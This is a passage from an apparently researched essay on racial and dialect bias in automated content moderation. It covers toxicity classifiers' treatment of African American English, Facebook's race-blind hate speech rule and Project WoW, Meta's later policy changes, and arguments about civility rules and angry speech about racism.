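Sap and colleagues conclude that awareness of dialect reduces bias, but workers in the two informed groups also read, in instructions included in the appendix, that certain words, including the suffix "-ass", are harmless in African American English. They may have changed their ratings because they were aware of the dialect or because they had read which words to excuse. Some may also have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced, as Sap and colleagues acknowledge. The experiment is therefore better evidence of what a platform could achieve with fuller instructions than of why the original raters objected.

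### Five datasets and a shared swearword

In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (2019), Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber tested whether the problem was confined to a few datasets. They trained a simple classifier on each of five sets of labelled tweets, including the two that Sap and colleagues used. They then ran all five classifiers on tweets by users whose language the same estimator rated as at least 80% Black-aligned or white-aligned.

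| Who labelled the training data | Classifier's label | Black-aligned tweets | White-aligned tweets | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two researchers (2016) | Sexism | 8.3% | 4.8% | 1.7 |
| Feminist and anti-racism activists (2016) | Sexism | 2.3% | 1.2% | 2.0 |
| Crowd workers (2017) | Offensive | 17.3% | 6.5% | 2.7 |
| A research team (2017) | Harassment | 3.2% | 2.3% | 1.4 |
| Crowd workers (2018) | Abusive | 17.8% | 8.0% | 2.2 |

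Only one of the eleven comparisons went significantly the other way, with the first classifier labelling 0.1% of Black-aligned tweets and 0.3% of white-aligned tweets as racist. The activists' labels did not prevent the inequality, although the activists presumably did not want to penalise Black speech.

These figures do not separate unequal error from differences in what people tweeted. Davidson and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison using only tweets that contained "bitch", which appeared in 1.7% of Black-aligned tweets and 0.5% of white-aligned ones. Most of the gaps narrowed. With the activists' labels, the ratio for sexism fell from 2.0 to 1.2, and the ratio for harassment from 1.4 to 1.1.

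By contrast, the classifier trained on the largest dataset labelled 7.4% of the Black-aligned tweets containing the word hateful, against 2.7% of the white-aligned ones, and labelled nearly all the rest in both groups abusive. A site that removed both hateful and abusive tweets would have treated the groups almost alike, but one that suspended people only for hateful tweets would have suspended more of the Black-aligned authors.

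Much of the original inequality therefore came from differences in how often each group used certain words. On a site that bans all swearing, this part of the inequality would be an unequal burden rather than an error, because even a perfect classifier would remove more than three times as large a share of Black-aligned tweets as of white-aligned tweets for this one word.

Two tweets can share keywords without being equivalent, and Davidson and colleagues concede that they cannot rule out real differences in abuse between the groups. Ruling them out would require human judgements of both the abuse and the tweeters' race.

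### Whose reactions the labels record

Classifiers apply their raters' norms to later speech, so a few people's reactions to the dialect can become a uniform rule across a site. If most raters object to sentences like "I saw his ass yesterday", a classifier will flag "his ass" even in conversations where everyone speaks the dialect.

The raters may also be far from the communities they judge. Davidson and colleagues note that 48% of the crowd workers who labeled the largest dataset were in Venezuela, and that its creators did not consider whether this affected the labels.

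In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) examined how people's beliefs relate to the ratings they give posts. In their first study, 641 Americans rated 15 posts and answered questions about their views, including a scale of racist beliefs that measures denial of racial inequality and resentment towards minorities. Five of the posts were in African American English and contained no swearing or racism. In one, the writer advised that there "ain't no problem in cutting ppl off" to make room for better friends.

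People who scored higher on that scale were more likely to rate the dialect posts as racist, but the correlation was only 0.09, so the scale accounted for less than 1% of the variation in ratings. It had no significant relationship with how offensive people found these posts. When posts expressed prejudice against Black people, higher scorers found them less offensive, and the correlation was much stronger, at −0.51. Raters' racial attitudes therefore do much more to explain why they miss racist posts than why they wrongly flag posts in dialect.

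In the second study, 173 people rated 571 posts, and the posts in African American English could include swearing. Conservatives and people with traditional values rated these posts as somewhat more offensive than other raters did. In the first study, people with more traditional values also objected more to swearing in posts that were not in the dialect (a correlation of 0.25), so the swearing may explain part of the reaction to the dialect posts.

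In the first study, Black and white raters did not differ significantly in how offensive they found the dialect posts, although the researchers had expected a difference. Recruiting more Black raters may therefore help less than one would hope, though raters who know the dialect well might still be useful. Some posts in the dialect are presumably rude by its speakers' own standards, and a classifier that flags those is correct.

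*Annotators with Attitudes* also reports a pilot study comparing Perspective's scores with different groups' ratings of whether the dialect posts were racist. The scores followed the ratings of people who believe in one "correct" English more closely than those of other people.

### Removing the bias from the model or the labels

Researchers have tried to stop classifiers from learning the link between dialect and toxicity. One approach, adversarial training, rewards a classifier for detecting toxicity but penalises it if a second model can predict the dialect from its internal calculations. *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Xia, Field and Tsvetkov, 2020) reports that this substantially reduced false positives for African American English with little loss in overall performance.

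Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021) reported less encouraging results in *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*. They began with an ordinary classifier trained on the larger set of tweets from the 2019 study. It was 94.2% accurate but wrongly flagged 65% of harmless tweets that contained swearwords and 10% of harmless tweets that mentioned a minority identity.

The researchers tried two kinds of remedy. For the first, they trained the classifier alongside a crude model given only the suspect clues, such as a tweet's dialect score or its swearwords. Because the crude model already accounts for those clues, training pushes the main classifier to learn from other features. The researchers then discarded the crude model. For the second remedy, they trained the classifier on only a third of the tweets, chosen to exclude those that are easy to classify from superficial clues.

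Both reduced some errors linked to particular words, but neither solved the dialect problem. Even when a method reduced the bias against the dialect, the classifier was still as likely as before to label tweets by Black authors as more toxic than tweets by white authors. Xia and colleagues' result is compatible with this, since a large fall in false positives can still leave a gap between groups.

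Changing the labels worked better. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-3, an early large language model, translate dialect tweets labeled toxic into white-aligned English. If the original classifier judged the translation harmless, they relabeled the original tweet as harmless. They then trained a new classifier on the revised data, and it showed less bias against both the dialect and Black authors.

This makes sense because the other methods keep the disputed labels and count any departure from them as an error. A classifier that stops flagging a harmless "his ass" will look less accurate if the phrase is still labelled toxic in the test data. But if GPT-3 softens a real insult while translating it, relabelling gives the insult a harmless label. Zhou and colleagues present the method only as a proof of concept. A platform that used it would need speakers of the dialect to check the new labels.

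### Newer classifiers and language models

Recent reviews still rely on this early work. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) draws on the two 2019 studies and *Annotators with Attitudes* for its evidence on dialect. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026) relies on research from 2021 for its statement that standard debiasing has not removed the disparity.

In *A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods*, Resende, Nery and colleagues (2024) tested older kinds of classifier, including Perspective, the open-source Detoxify models and several tools that judge whether a text is positive or negative. They found bias in most of the tools using tweets, YouTube data and two collections of spoken interviews, so the problem is not limited to Twitter.

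*How AI Fails* reports a 2025 benchmark of toxic-bert, a free classifier trained on Jigsaw's data, on 10,000 tweets in African American English and 10,000 in standard American English. The average toxicity score was 0.28 for the African American English tweets and 0.15 for the others. The paper gives the ratio as 1.8 for toxicity and 8.8 for "identity hate".

The second ratio is large, but both averages, 0.046 and 0.005, are far below any likely threshold. The toxicity average is also misleading on its own, because the median for dialect tweets was only about 0.05 and a minority with high scores pulled up the average. A site would flag those high-scoring tweets, so the important question is how many of them were harmless.

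The benchmark cannot settle this question, because its author assumed that all 20,000 tweets were harmless. The two sets of tweets did not match in content, and the dialect labels came from Blodgett and colleagues' estimator, so swearing could again have raised both the dialect and toxicity scores. Toxic-bert was also an old model by then, and its makers already recommended their Detoxify library instead. Switching may not help much, because Detoxify scores profanity as toxic "regardless of the tone or the intent of the author", according to documentation quoted by Hartmann and colleagues.

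Large language models might do better because they use more of the context. In *Who Speaks Matters* (2024), Malik, Ng and colleagues tested four of them on 3,000 sentences, including 600 hateful ones. They rewrote each sentence in five varieties of English and counted how often this changed a model's classification.

| Model | Verdicts changed by African American English | Verdicts changed by British English |
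|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 8.5% | 10.5% |
| Llama-3-70B | 10.1% | 12.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 14.4% | 12.6% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 20.0% | 20.6% |

British English versions changed about as many verdicts as African American English versions, so the totals suggest general instability more than a specific prejudice. In GPT-4-turbo and Llama-3-70B, sentences first judged harmless usually stayed that way and some judged hateful became harmless, so a changed verdict wasn't always a penalty. But changes from harmless to hateful affected the African American and Jamaican versions more than the others.

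The weak point of this test is the rewriting, because a small language model produced the dialect versions and some read like caricature. It turned "I would put it back in after the procedure" into a much longer sentence that included "Ah ain't got time fo' no mess". The verdict changed to hateful, possibly because of the added words rather than the dialect. All four models are also long out of date.

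*Policy Over Purpose* (2026) tested eight newer systems on reclaimed slurs and found that all did worst on language reclaimed in Black communities.

### The same content in two dialects

A better test would use real dialect posts and change only the dialect. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues used this meaning-matched design in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024), with 2,019 tweets in African American English and a translation of each into standard American English. One tweet began "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its translation began "I am so happy".

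They put each version into a prompt such as "A person who says … tends to be" and compared the probabilities that a language model gave to words like "intelligent" or "lazy" as the next word. Neither version mentioned race, and both had the same meaning, so topic could not explain a difference in the probabilities. Matching removes differences in subject that exist in real life, so they also ran the test on unrelated tweets in the two dialects and got similar results.

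In five families of models, including GPT-4, the five adjectives most strongly associated with African American English were nearly all negative, and "rude" was among them in every family. In hypothetical trials where the only evidence was something the defendant had said, the models convicted 68.7% of dialect speakers and 62.1% of speakers of standard English. Training with human feedback made the models' output about Black people more favourable when race was mentioned openly, but had no clear effect on their associations with the dialect.

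Hofmann and colleagues tested how models judge speakers, whereas a moderator judges posts. A model could associate the dialect with rudeness and still apply a civility rule correctly. The association is a reason to test moderation directly, which the same pairs would allow. Suppose a moderator sees 2,000 pairs and flags both versions in 100 of them, only the dialect version in 60 and only the standard version in 20. It has flagged 8% of the dialect posts and 6% of the standard ones. The entire difference comes from the 80 pairs in which it treated the same content differently.

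The results of such a test depend on the translations. If a translator turns "his ass" into "him", the pair tests vocabulary as well as grammar, and a difference in scores may reflect a ban on swearing. If the translator keeps "ass" in both versions, the pair doesn't test the dialect expression that Perspective scored incorrectly.

*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) describes one way to limit translation problems by keeping only examples that annotators find natural and on which the model's predictions are stable. The study tested whether six open-weight language models would continue a text in the dialect it began in, and did not involve moderation. The models preferred standard English even after a passage in African American English. Double negatives such as "ain't nobody", which are not rude in any dialect, triggered this preference most strongly.

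## Facebook's race-blind hate speech rule

Better training data could partly correct the errors of Perspective and the dialect classifiers, but Facebook had a different problem. Its hate speech rule protected every race and both sexes equally, but its software mostly deleted posts expressing contempt for white people and men, while many of the posts that users considered most hateful stayed up.

### What the rule prohibited

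Meta, Facebook's parent company, forbids attacks on people based on a "protected characteristic". The December 2024 version of the rule lists race, ethnicity, national origin, disability, religion, caste, sexual orientation, sex, gender identity and serious disease. The list names characteristics rather than groups, so men have the same protection as women. According to The Future of Free Speech (2023), a think tank, Facebook first defined an "attack" in August 2018, as violent or dehumanising speech, statements of inferiority, and calls for exclusion or segregation. It sorted attacks into three tiers of severity based on what the writer said, regardless of which group the writer attacked.

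The rule could have strange results. In 2017, the news organisation ProPublica published the content of Facebook's training slides for moderators. On one slide, Facebook asked which of three groups the rule protected: female drivers, Black children or white men. The answer was white men, because race and sex were both protected characteristics. Driving and age were not, and a group defined partly by an unprotected trait lost most of its protection. For the same reason, moderators left up a congressman's call to kill "radicalized" Muslims but removed a post by the Black Lives Matter activist Didi Delgado that began "All white people are racist". They also disabled Delgado's account for seven days. By December 2024, the rule also protected age when combined with another protected characteristic, so it covered Black children.

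The rule also covered much ordinary incivility. Vanity Fair (2019) describes Facebook taking down the phrase "men are scum" at a time when the news was full of reports of men's misconduct. For *Men Are Scum*, Nurik (2019) interviewed women whose posts Facebook had censored in this way. Few readers would take the phrase as a serious denial of men's equal standing, but Facebook removed it under the rule because it expresses contempt for a sex.

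Facebook's policy staff considered an exception that would protect women against all hate speech but men only against explicit calls for violence, according to Butterflies and Wheels' *A much-debated topic in Menlo Park*, a blog post quoting the Vanity Fair article. Facebook would have removed "women are scum" but could have allowed "men are scum." Monika Bickert, the head of global policy management, was reluctant to treat the two sexes differently, and Facebook kept the rule as it was.

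### Why the software mostly found contempt for white people and men

In mid-2019, Facebook began letting its software delete hate speech without prior human review, according to *Facebook will start policing anti-Black hate speech more aggressively than anti-White comments* (Dwoskin, Tiku and Kelly, 2020), a Washington Post article based on internal documents. A second Post article, which the Press Herald carried in November 2021, explains what went wrong.

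Because the rule did not distinguish between targets, Facebook had no reason to make its software search harder for attacks on one group than on another. The software became best at finding the most common attacks, such as "men are pigs". Facebook exempted many slurs, but not insults like this one, from automatic deletion because the software could not reliably tell hostile uses of slurs from friendly or colloquial ones within a community. The exemption spared some people who had reclaimed a slur, but it also left hostile uses online until somebody reported them.

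Some of the worst posts were probably also harder to detect. One in the researchers' collection misspelled "immigrants", and another captioned a picture of a chimpanzee as Michelle Obama, though neither the picture nor the words would be hateful alone.

Moderation software can do well on average and still miss most of the worst posts. Suppose users write 10,000 insults like "men are pigs" and 1,000 racist posts that rely on pictures or odd spellings. If the software deletes 90% of the first kind and 20% of the second, it removes 9,200 of the 11,000 posts, or 84%. But 98% of its deletions are of the milder kind, and 800 racist posts remain.

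Such a problem would not have appeared in Facebook's published figures. The company said in 2019 that its software found over 80% of hate speech before users reported it, and by late 2020 the figure was 95%. The statement quoted in Fox Business' *Facebook ditches racially neutral approach to policing hate speech* describes this as a share "of the content we remove", so hate speech that nobody found was not counted. An engineer who resigned over the issue blamed a "myopic focus on bad metrics", according to a July 2020 NBC News report reposted by El Infonet.

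### Comparing removals with what users found harmful

Facebook's researchers spent two years on a study known as Project WoW, for "worst of the worst". In 2019, they asked more than 10,000 users to rate 75 examples of hate speech from the platform. Of the ten that users rated worst, five attacked Black people and two attacked LGBTQ people. The other three were violent comments about women, Mexicans and white people. The researchers expected executives to worry about conservative opinion, so they also visited white conservatives in Southern states, who largely agreed about which posts were worst.

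The violent comment about white people suggests that users considered the severity of an attack as well as its target. The ranking also depends on which 75 posts the researchers chose. If the sampled posts about Black people were more vicious than the others, they would rank worst even if users cared equally about every group. Other internal research avoided this problem by comparing similar language. According to El Infonet, attacks on Black and Hispanic people upset American users on both sides of politics more than the same type of attack on white people or men.

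By contrast, roughly 90% of the "hate speech" subject to removal by the software expressed contempt, inferiority or disgust towards white people and men, according to an internal document from April 2020 cited in the Press Herald article. The period this figure covers is unclear. Researchers found that 55% of the content users reported as most harmful in 2019 was directed at four groups: Black people, Muslims, LGBTQ people and Jews.

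User reports are a poor standard for judging automatic removals, so comparing the 90% with the 55% can mislead. If the software deletes "men are pigs" before anyone sees it, nobody can report it. Reports would then contain relatively few attacks on men even if users objected to all attacks equally. Organised campaigns also distort reports. Anti-racism activists told Facebook's civil rights auditors that opponents reported everything the activists posted, hoping moderators would wrongly remove some of it.

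The same weakness affects a leaked internal chart, which compared automatic removals with user reports for each target group. White people made up a larger share of the targets in removals than in reports, while Black, Jewish and transgender people made up a smaller share. The employee who posted the chart concluded that the tools "disproportionately defend white men". NBC dates the chart to July 2019. Dwoskin and colleagues say employees posted it in June 2020, during the protests over the killing of George Floyd. They also say the derogatory terms removed most often were "white trash", a gay slur and "cracker".

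The survey is stronger evidence, since its participants rated posts whether or not the software would have deleted them. Together with the 90% figure, it makes a good case that Facebook's automatic deletions overlapped little with the posts users found most harmful. It does not show that the deletions were mistakes. Removing "Men are pigs", for example, was correct because the post broke the rule. The software erred mainly by missing attacks on minorities.

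### Black users' posts and accounts

All these figures concern the people a post attacks. Black users also complained that Facebook deleted their own posts, especially posts about racism. Dwoskin and colleagues explain that describing discrimination can involve criticising white people, and the software often deleted such criticism as an attack on a race.

Some of these deletions were errors. Leslie Mac, who ran a service supporting Black activism, was locked out of Facebook for telling "white folks" that their silence about public racism was violence. The post does not appear to have broken the rule, and ProPublica reports that Facebook apologised and restored her account after the technology site TechCrunch wrote about it. Other deletions followed the rule. Delgado's statement about all white people, for example, was a generalisation about a race. People who discuss racism have more reason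 than most to make such generalisations, so the rule burdened them more even when moderators applied it correctly.

Mac and Delgado lost their posts before Facebook allowed automatic deletion of hate speech, so software alone did not cause the removals. To protect privacy, Facebook did not show human reviewers the surrounding comments, accompanying photos or the writer's profile. This left reviewers with little context for deciding whether someone was insulting white people or describing an experience.

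Users learned to word their posts to get around the rule. Lace Watkins, who ran a 10,000-member page on anti-racism, typed "wipipo" instead of "white." Members of a private group for Black women avoided putting "hate" and "men" in the same phrase. These are individual accounts, and the problem was not measured until a controlled study of posts about racism.

Facebook commissioned a two-year outside audit of its main app in the United States, led by Laura Murphy, a civil rights specialist, and the lawyer Megan Cacace. The audit did not cover Instagram. In the final report, *Facebook's Civil Rights Audit*, Murphy and Cacace (2020) write that moderators had been removing too many posts that condemned hate speech. Facebook rewrote its guidance to make clear that such posts were acceptable and reported fewer wrongful removals afterwards, but gave no figure. The auditors also asked Facebook to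 examine appeals by type of violation, because an unusual number of successful appeals against one category of hate speech removal would probably mean that moderators needed better guidance there.

The auditors never saw the findings of Project WoW. Murphy told the Post that Facebook had said it did not record which groups were the targets of hate speech. Facebook's researchers had evidently collected some such data. Murphy did not allege bad intent, but called it "deeply concerning" that Facebook had not shared the figures.

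In mid-2019, Facebook researchers tested proposed new rules for the system that automatically disables Instagram accounts for bullying and other violations. Under those rules, American users whose activity suggested they were Black were about 50% more likely to lose their accounts than those whose activity suggested they were white. Employees told NBC that managers then ordered the researchers to stop studying racial bias in the system and not to share the result. Instagram introduced a slightly different version of the rules and did not let the researchers test it.

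Facebook did not deny stopping some of this research, but said the method was flawed. The method did have limits. Facebook did not allow the researchers to ask users their race, so they relied on "multicultural affinity", an advertising category based on behaviour, which would also include some people who only followed Black culture. The published result is a ratio without the underlying rates, and it does not show whether error, burden or conduct caused the difference. The sensible next step would have been for people to review a sample of the disabled accounts without knowing the owners' likely race. In November 2021, after two more years of criticism, Meta said it was looking into whether its platforms treated users differently by race, according to MPR News' *Facebook will examine whether it treats Black users differently* (2021).

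### What the researchers proposed and what Facebook adopted

The Project WoW team was ready to present its remedy in December 2019. The software would automatically delete hate speech against only five groups: Black people, Jews, Muslims, LGBTQ people and people of mixed race. It would still delete direct threats against anyone, and users could report other attacks for human review. The researchers hoped to add other vulnerable groups after retraining the software. The proposal would keep the written rule and change only which violations the software deleted automatically.

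Joel Kaplan, Facebook's vice president for global public policy, and other executives rejected most of this proposal in February 2020. They objected that it protected a few groups and left out others, including women and Mexicans. A document prepared for Kaplan also warned of resistance from "conservative partners", some of whom might regard hatred of transgender people as an expression of opinion. People familiar with the debate told the Post that this political concern explained the decision, but Facebook's spokesman, Andy Stone, said Kaplan was concerned about hate speech that the software would no longer delete.

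Stone's two examples were statements that women are inferior and expressions of contempt for multiracial people. The first fits the proposal, but the second is puzzling because mixed-race people were one of the five groups the software would have continued to protect.

Facebook adopted a narrower change, which it announced to a small group of staff in October 2020. The software stopped automatically deleting contemptuous comments about white people, men and Americans.

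| Type of post | Before the change | Researchers' proposal | Adopted in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contempt for white people, men or Americans | Automatic deletion | Review if reported | Review if reported |
| Contempt for women or Mexicans | Automatic deletion | Review if reported | Automatic deletion |
| Hate speech against the five groups | Automatic deletion, except for many slurs | Automatic deletion by retrained software | Automatic deletion, with priority for severe attacks |
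| Direct threats against anyone | Automatic deletion | Automatic deletion | Automatic deletion |

According to internal documents, the change reduced deletions by about 10,000 a day. The published accounts do not give the total number of posts the software deleted, so they do not show how much of the supposed 90% the change eliminated.

The change should have helped people whose posts were removed for criticising white people. It did less for people facing racist abuse, because leaving up posts such as "Men are pigs" does not in itself help software detect slurs. Facebook also began scoring attacks by their likely harm, so that "Gay people are disgusting" took priority over "Men are pigs". Critics inside the company still told the Post that these were half-measures that left minorities more likely to encounter racist language.

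### Two ideas of neutrality

Facebook's case for process neutrality was stronger than its critics sometimes allowed. It had one set of standards for billions of people, and in 2020 a spokeswoman said it was "very difficult to parse out who is privileged and who is marginalized globally". A persecuted minority in one country may be the ruling majority in a neighboring one. A company that decides which groups deserve more protection takes sides in conflicts it may understand poorly, and powerful groups will lobby it to change the list. A man whom strangers abuse for being male may also reasonably ask why his protection should depend on how other men are doing.

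Supporters of outcome neutrality judge moderation software by the purpose of the rule it enforces. Facebook said it banned hate speech because such speech "creates an environment of intimidation and exclusion". They argue that if contempt for men seldom has that effect and racist abuse often does, software that deletes mostly contempt for men does not serve the rule's purpose. The law professor Danielle Citron argued in 2017 that race-blind rules protect those who need it least. In 2021, David Brody, of the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, responded to the charge that the researchers' proposal would favour some groups. He said the existing algorithm already did.

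Brody had a point, because Facebook's enforcement was not really neutral even by the first standard. The written rule banned both slurs and contempt for men, but the software could delete one automatically and often not the other. Facebook had technical reasons for this, but it still chose between kinds of attack in a way that favoured some targets.

Facebook could have followed the survey without listing any groups by automatically deleting only the kinds of post that users rated worst, whoever the target was. That would have covered the violent comment about white people but not "men are pigs." It would have answered much of the executives' objection, but some disagreement would have remained. Users also rated the same language as worse when it targeted some groups, and a score based on their ratings would have carried that difference into enforcement. Posts attacking groups that few of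 the raters knew much about might also have scored too low.

### Looser rules and newer software

In January 2025, Meta rewrote the rule and renamed it "hateful conduct". Schneider (2025), in *Meta removes many hate speech protections*, writes that the new version dropped the statement about intimidation and exclusion, along with every mention of offline violence. Citing political and religious debate about transgender and gay people, it also allowed users to allege "mental illness or abnormality when based on gender or sexual orientation". Fortune (2025) notes that the rule still banned other slurs, Holocaust denial and blackface.

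In practice, this permission favours one side in arguments about gay and transgender people, because it allows an insult that the other side has little reason to use. Meta's stated reason for the permission concerned those arguments, although, taken literally, it is as neutral as the old rule and would also let someone call heterosexuals mentally ill. EFF objected that Meta had loosened its rules selectively, mainly in favour of speech against LGBTQ people. FIRE, an American free-speech organisation, was more hopeful about Meta's wider changes to moderation, including its aim of regaining the trust of users who thought its decisions biased.

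The episode supports one argument for process neutrality. Once a company decides to treat some characteristics differently, a change in politics can turn that treatment against the people it was meant to help.

Meta also limited automatic enforcement mainly to illegal content and the most severe violations, such as terrorism and child exploitation. This probably means that fewer posts are deleted automatically, including both "men are pigs" and milder attacks on minorities, and that more are left for users to report. In March 2026, Meta (2026) announced that more advanced AI systems would take over more of the work. It said they could adapt to slang, code words and the norms of small subcultures, an ability the older software lacked when handling slurs and posts about racism. In early tests, the new systems caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as review teams did, with over 60%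 fewer mistakes. The other published results concern scams, impersonation and stolen accounts. Meta says it evaluates the systems for bias, but none of the published results covers hate speech or compares groups.

*Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings* (Wallace, 2026) reports that some Meta employees warned the company was handing reviews to language models too fast and with too little oversight. It also describes several errors during that autumn's elections. On 17 October, Instagram suspended the account of No Kings, an American protest coalition, for about 90 minutes during a national day of action to encourage early voting. Meta first attributed the suspension to unusually high account activity, then said the next day that its security systems had detected an AI tool reading profiles and posts. Neither explanation involves a civility rule, but the case shows how little outsiders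 can learn about why an automated system acted.

In Brazil, President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva's campaign accused Meta of restricting his accounts more than those of his opponent, Flávio Bolsonaro. The electoral court ordered Meta to treat both candidates equally, and later gave it 24 hours to prove that it had not restricted either of them. Meta denied unequal treatment and blamed technical errors. The electoral prosecutor's office replied that the errors had varied by candidate, which it said undermined Meta's explanation. Bolsonaro's campaign also complained of unfair treatment.

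## Posts about experiencing racism, and the argument over angry speech

Black users' complaints about Facebook concerned individual posts. In *Won't you be my neighbor?*, a Stanford psychology dissertation, Lee (2023) studied the problem using millions of posts from a neighbourhood social network. Lee and colleagues published the research in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2024. They found that both software and people were unusually likely to flag posts in which users described being targets of racism.

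These posts are also a difficult case for civility rules in general, because someone who has just been insulted on their own street may have good reason to sound angry. Philosophers disagree about whether a rule should require them to calm down before posting.

### Flags from software and from neighbours

In a 2024 paper, Lee compared posts about racial discrimination in the neighbourhood with posts about bad experiences unrelated to race. The paper tested five widely used moderation algorithms from major online platforms, including the newest large language models at the time. All five flagged the posts about racism as toxic disproportionately often. Real neighbours wrote the posts, so the result does not depend on invented sentences like those in Jigsaw's template test.

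Human users also flagged the posts about racism disproportionately. This rules out a purely technical explanation, such as words missing from a program's vocabulary, although it is not fully independent evidence because moderation software learns from people's judgements. It also suggests that having ordinary users review the software's decisions would correct fewer of these mistakes than a platform might hope.

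Nextdoor faced similar complaints during the protests of 2020. In BuzzFeed News' *Nextdoor Says It Supports Black Lives Matter*, users said that moderators had deleted comments that said "Black Lives Matter". Viviene Huston, a 21-year-old in Atlanta, noticed that her neighbourhood's feed had no posts mentioning the phrase after five days of demonstrations. Moderators might have deleted such posts, or nobody might have written any, so a study needs the posts themselves to tell which happened.

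### Whether tone or topic explains the gap

Lee's comparison rules out a general bias against complaints as the explanation. With such a bias, moderators and algorithms would flag a post about a stolen bicycle as readily as one about a racist remark.

The comparison does not rule out tone as the explanation. People may write more angrily about racism than about a stolen bicycle. Suppose there are 1,000 posts on each subject, and 600 of the posts about racism are angry but only 200 of the others are. A moderator who ignores the subject and flags 20% of angry posts and 5% of calm ones will flag 140 posts about racism and 80 of the others. The whole difference would come from tone. To test for this, researchers would need to compare equally angry posts on the two subjects.

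The comparison also doesn't separate reporting racism from merely mentioning race. The race-neutral posts presumably contain few words like "Black" and "white", and such words might raise a toxicity score, as "gay" once did in Perspective. A better comparison for this purpose would be with posts that mention race without complaining about anything, such as a notice for a Black history event. People describing an incident may also repeat the slur that someone shouted at them, so the software may be reacting to the abuser's words.

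*Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation* (2024) audited five moderation services, from Perspective, Google Cloud, Anthropic, OctoAI and OpenAI, using seven datasets and nine identity groups. Among texts that the services should have allowed, they flagged those about an identity group more often than others. The topic is therefore probably part of the explanation for the software's behaviour, though the audit is weaker evidence about the neighbours.

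If the software flags posts about experiencing racism because they contain the word "white", the flags are errors. If it correctly detects anger in those posts, the rule itself burdens people who have been mistreated more than others, and more accurate software would only enforce the rule more thoroughly.

### Onlookers and reworded guidelines

In an experiment on onlookers, Lee's team also found that seeing such a post suppressed gave Black Americans a more negative view of the community and their place in it. In the dissertation, Lee writes that viewers felt more alienated from both the community and the platform that hosted it.

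These people had not written the posts, so a count of deleted posts understates the harm. But the effect depends on people noticing a deletion, and most deleted posts leave no trace. Onlookers may learn of a deletion only if the writer complains or the platform leaves a notice. Someone who feels less welcome may also still keep posting.

The 2024 paper tested a remedy and found that reframing the community guidelines reduced what the researchers call silencing behaviour among people across the political spectrum. New guidelines do not change how angry a post is or what it is about, so some of the original flagging must have come from how people understood the rule. Many users may have thought they were enforcing it correctly.

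Such a change need not favour any group. A platform could add a sentence like "You may describe how someone treated you, even if it reflects badly on your neighbours", which is as formally neutral as a ban on insults. The platform would still need to check that users kept flagging real abuse, since a rewording that made people flag less of everything would also reduce flags on posts about racism.

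Rewording would not affect a traditional classifier until the platform collected new labels and retrained it. A platform could put the same sentence in a language-model moderator's prompt, but the model may respond differently from the human users in the experiment, so the platform would still need to test the model.

### The case for angry speech

Some critics would object to the rule even if better guidelines and software eliminated every error, and moderators deleted posts about racism only when the writer really was hostile. Yang, Tagore and Foucault Welles (2025) note that disclosing experiences of racism on social media can benefit people in unique ways. Their study's title begins "I'm so sick and tired of this", and a rule that allows such disclosures only in a pleasant tone would exclude much of what people want to say.

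The political philosopher Iris Marion Young gave one version of the objection in *Inclusion and Democracy* (2000). She distinguished keeping people out of a discussion from "internal exclusion", in which they may take part but others dismiss what they say because of how they say it. Norms of calm and orderly speech can have this effect, because listeners tend to treat calm as a sign of objectivity and anger as a sign that the speaker has lost control. A demand for calm is also much harder to meet for people with a grievance than for people who are content with how things are.

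Lynn Sanders, a political scientist, raised a related problem in *Against Deliberation* (1997), drawing on research on American juries, in which men and people of higher status tended to talk more and have more influence. A discussion that rewards moderate, well-reasoned contributions will favour people who already know how to sound moderate and whom others consider reasonable. Sanders suggested giving more room to testimony, in which people tell their own story in their own words without first showing that it serves a common purpose. A post about being followed around a shop is testimony in this sense.

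In *The Aptness of Anger* (2018), the philosopher Amia Srinivasan answers people who tell victims of injustice that anger will only harm their cause. She argues that an emotion can be fitting without being useful. Anger is fitting if it is about a real wrong and in proportion to it. Someone whose fitting anger would put off potential allies must choose between responding properly to the wrong and looking after their own interests. Srinivasan regards having to make this choice as a further injustice.

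A civility rule can create this choice. If software deletes angry posts, expressing anger is useless to the writer because nobody reads the post, even if readers would have been sympathetic.

Srinivasan's conditions would make a poor moderation rule, however. A moderator cannot tell from a post whether the incident happened, let alone whether the anger is proportionate. People who spread hatred usually believe that someone has wronged them too. A platform that allowed only fitting anger would have to decide which grievances were justified, and those decisions would favor some viewpoints much more directly than a ban on insults would. Srinivasan's argument is a better reason to tolerate anger in general than to exempt only fitting anger.

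### One complaint in three wordings

An invented example shows what a calmer wording can lose. A Black woman returns to her block of flats, where a neighbour stops her. She writes:

"Third time this month some white neighbour has demanded to know what I'm doing at my own damn front door. I'm sick of you people treating me like a burglar."

Worried that the platform will delete this, she replaces it:

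"A neighbour asked me today whether I live here. It would be nice if we could all be a bit more welcoming."

Nothing in the second version is false, but it leaves out the two earlier incidents, the race of the people involved, the demanding way the question was asked and the suspicion of burglary. It also turns an accusation into a general wish and hides how close the writer is to losing patience. A neighbour reading it would reasonably conclude that little had happened.

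A defender of civility could point out that she did not have to leave out so much. She could have written:

"For the third time this month, a white neighbour has demanded to know why I am at my own front door. I'm Black, and nobody asks my white flatmate. I am very angry about this."

This version restores nearly all the missing facts and adds a comparison that makes the complaint more convincing. But the writer now reports her anger instead of expressing it, and readers may take it less seriously. She has also dropped "you people", which showed that she holds the other residents responsible. There is more reason for a civility rule to discourage that phrase than any other part of the original, because some of those residents have done nothing wrong.

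So calm wording does not have to lose much information, but a civility rule may still lead people to leave information out. A writer who does not know why the first version got into trouble has little reason to choose the third version over the second, and the second is safer. Writing the third version while upset also takes effort, and some people may have to make more of that effort than others. *Why might members of racially minoritized groups seek anonymity* starts from the expectation that Black people who face more everyday discrimination feel more pressure to adapt how they speak and manage their emotions when they deal with white people.

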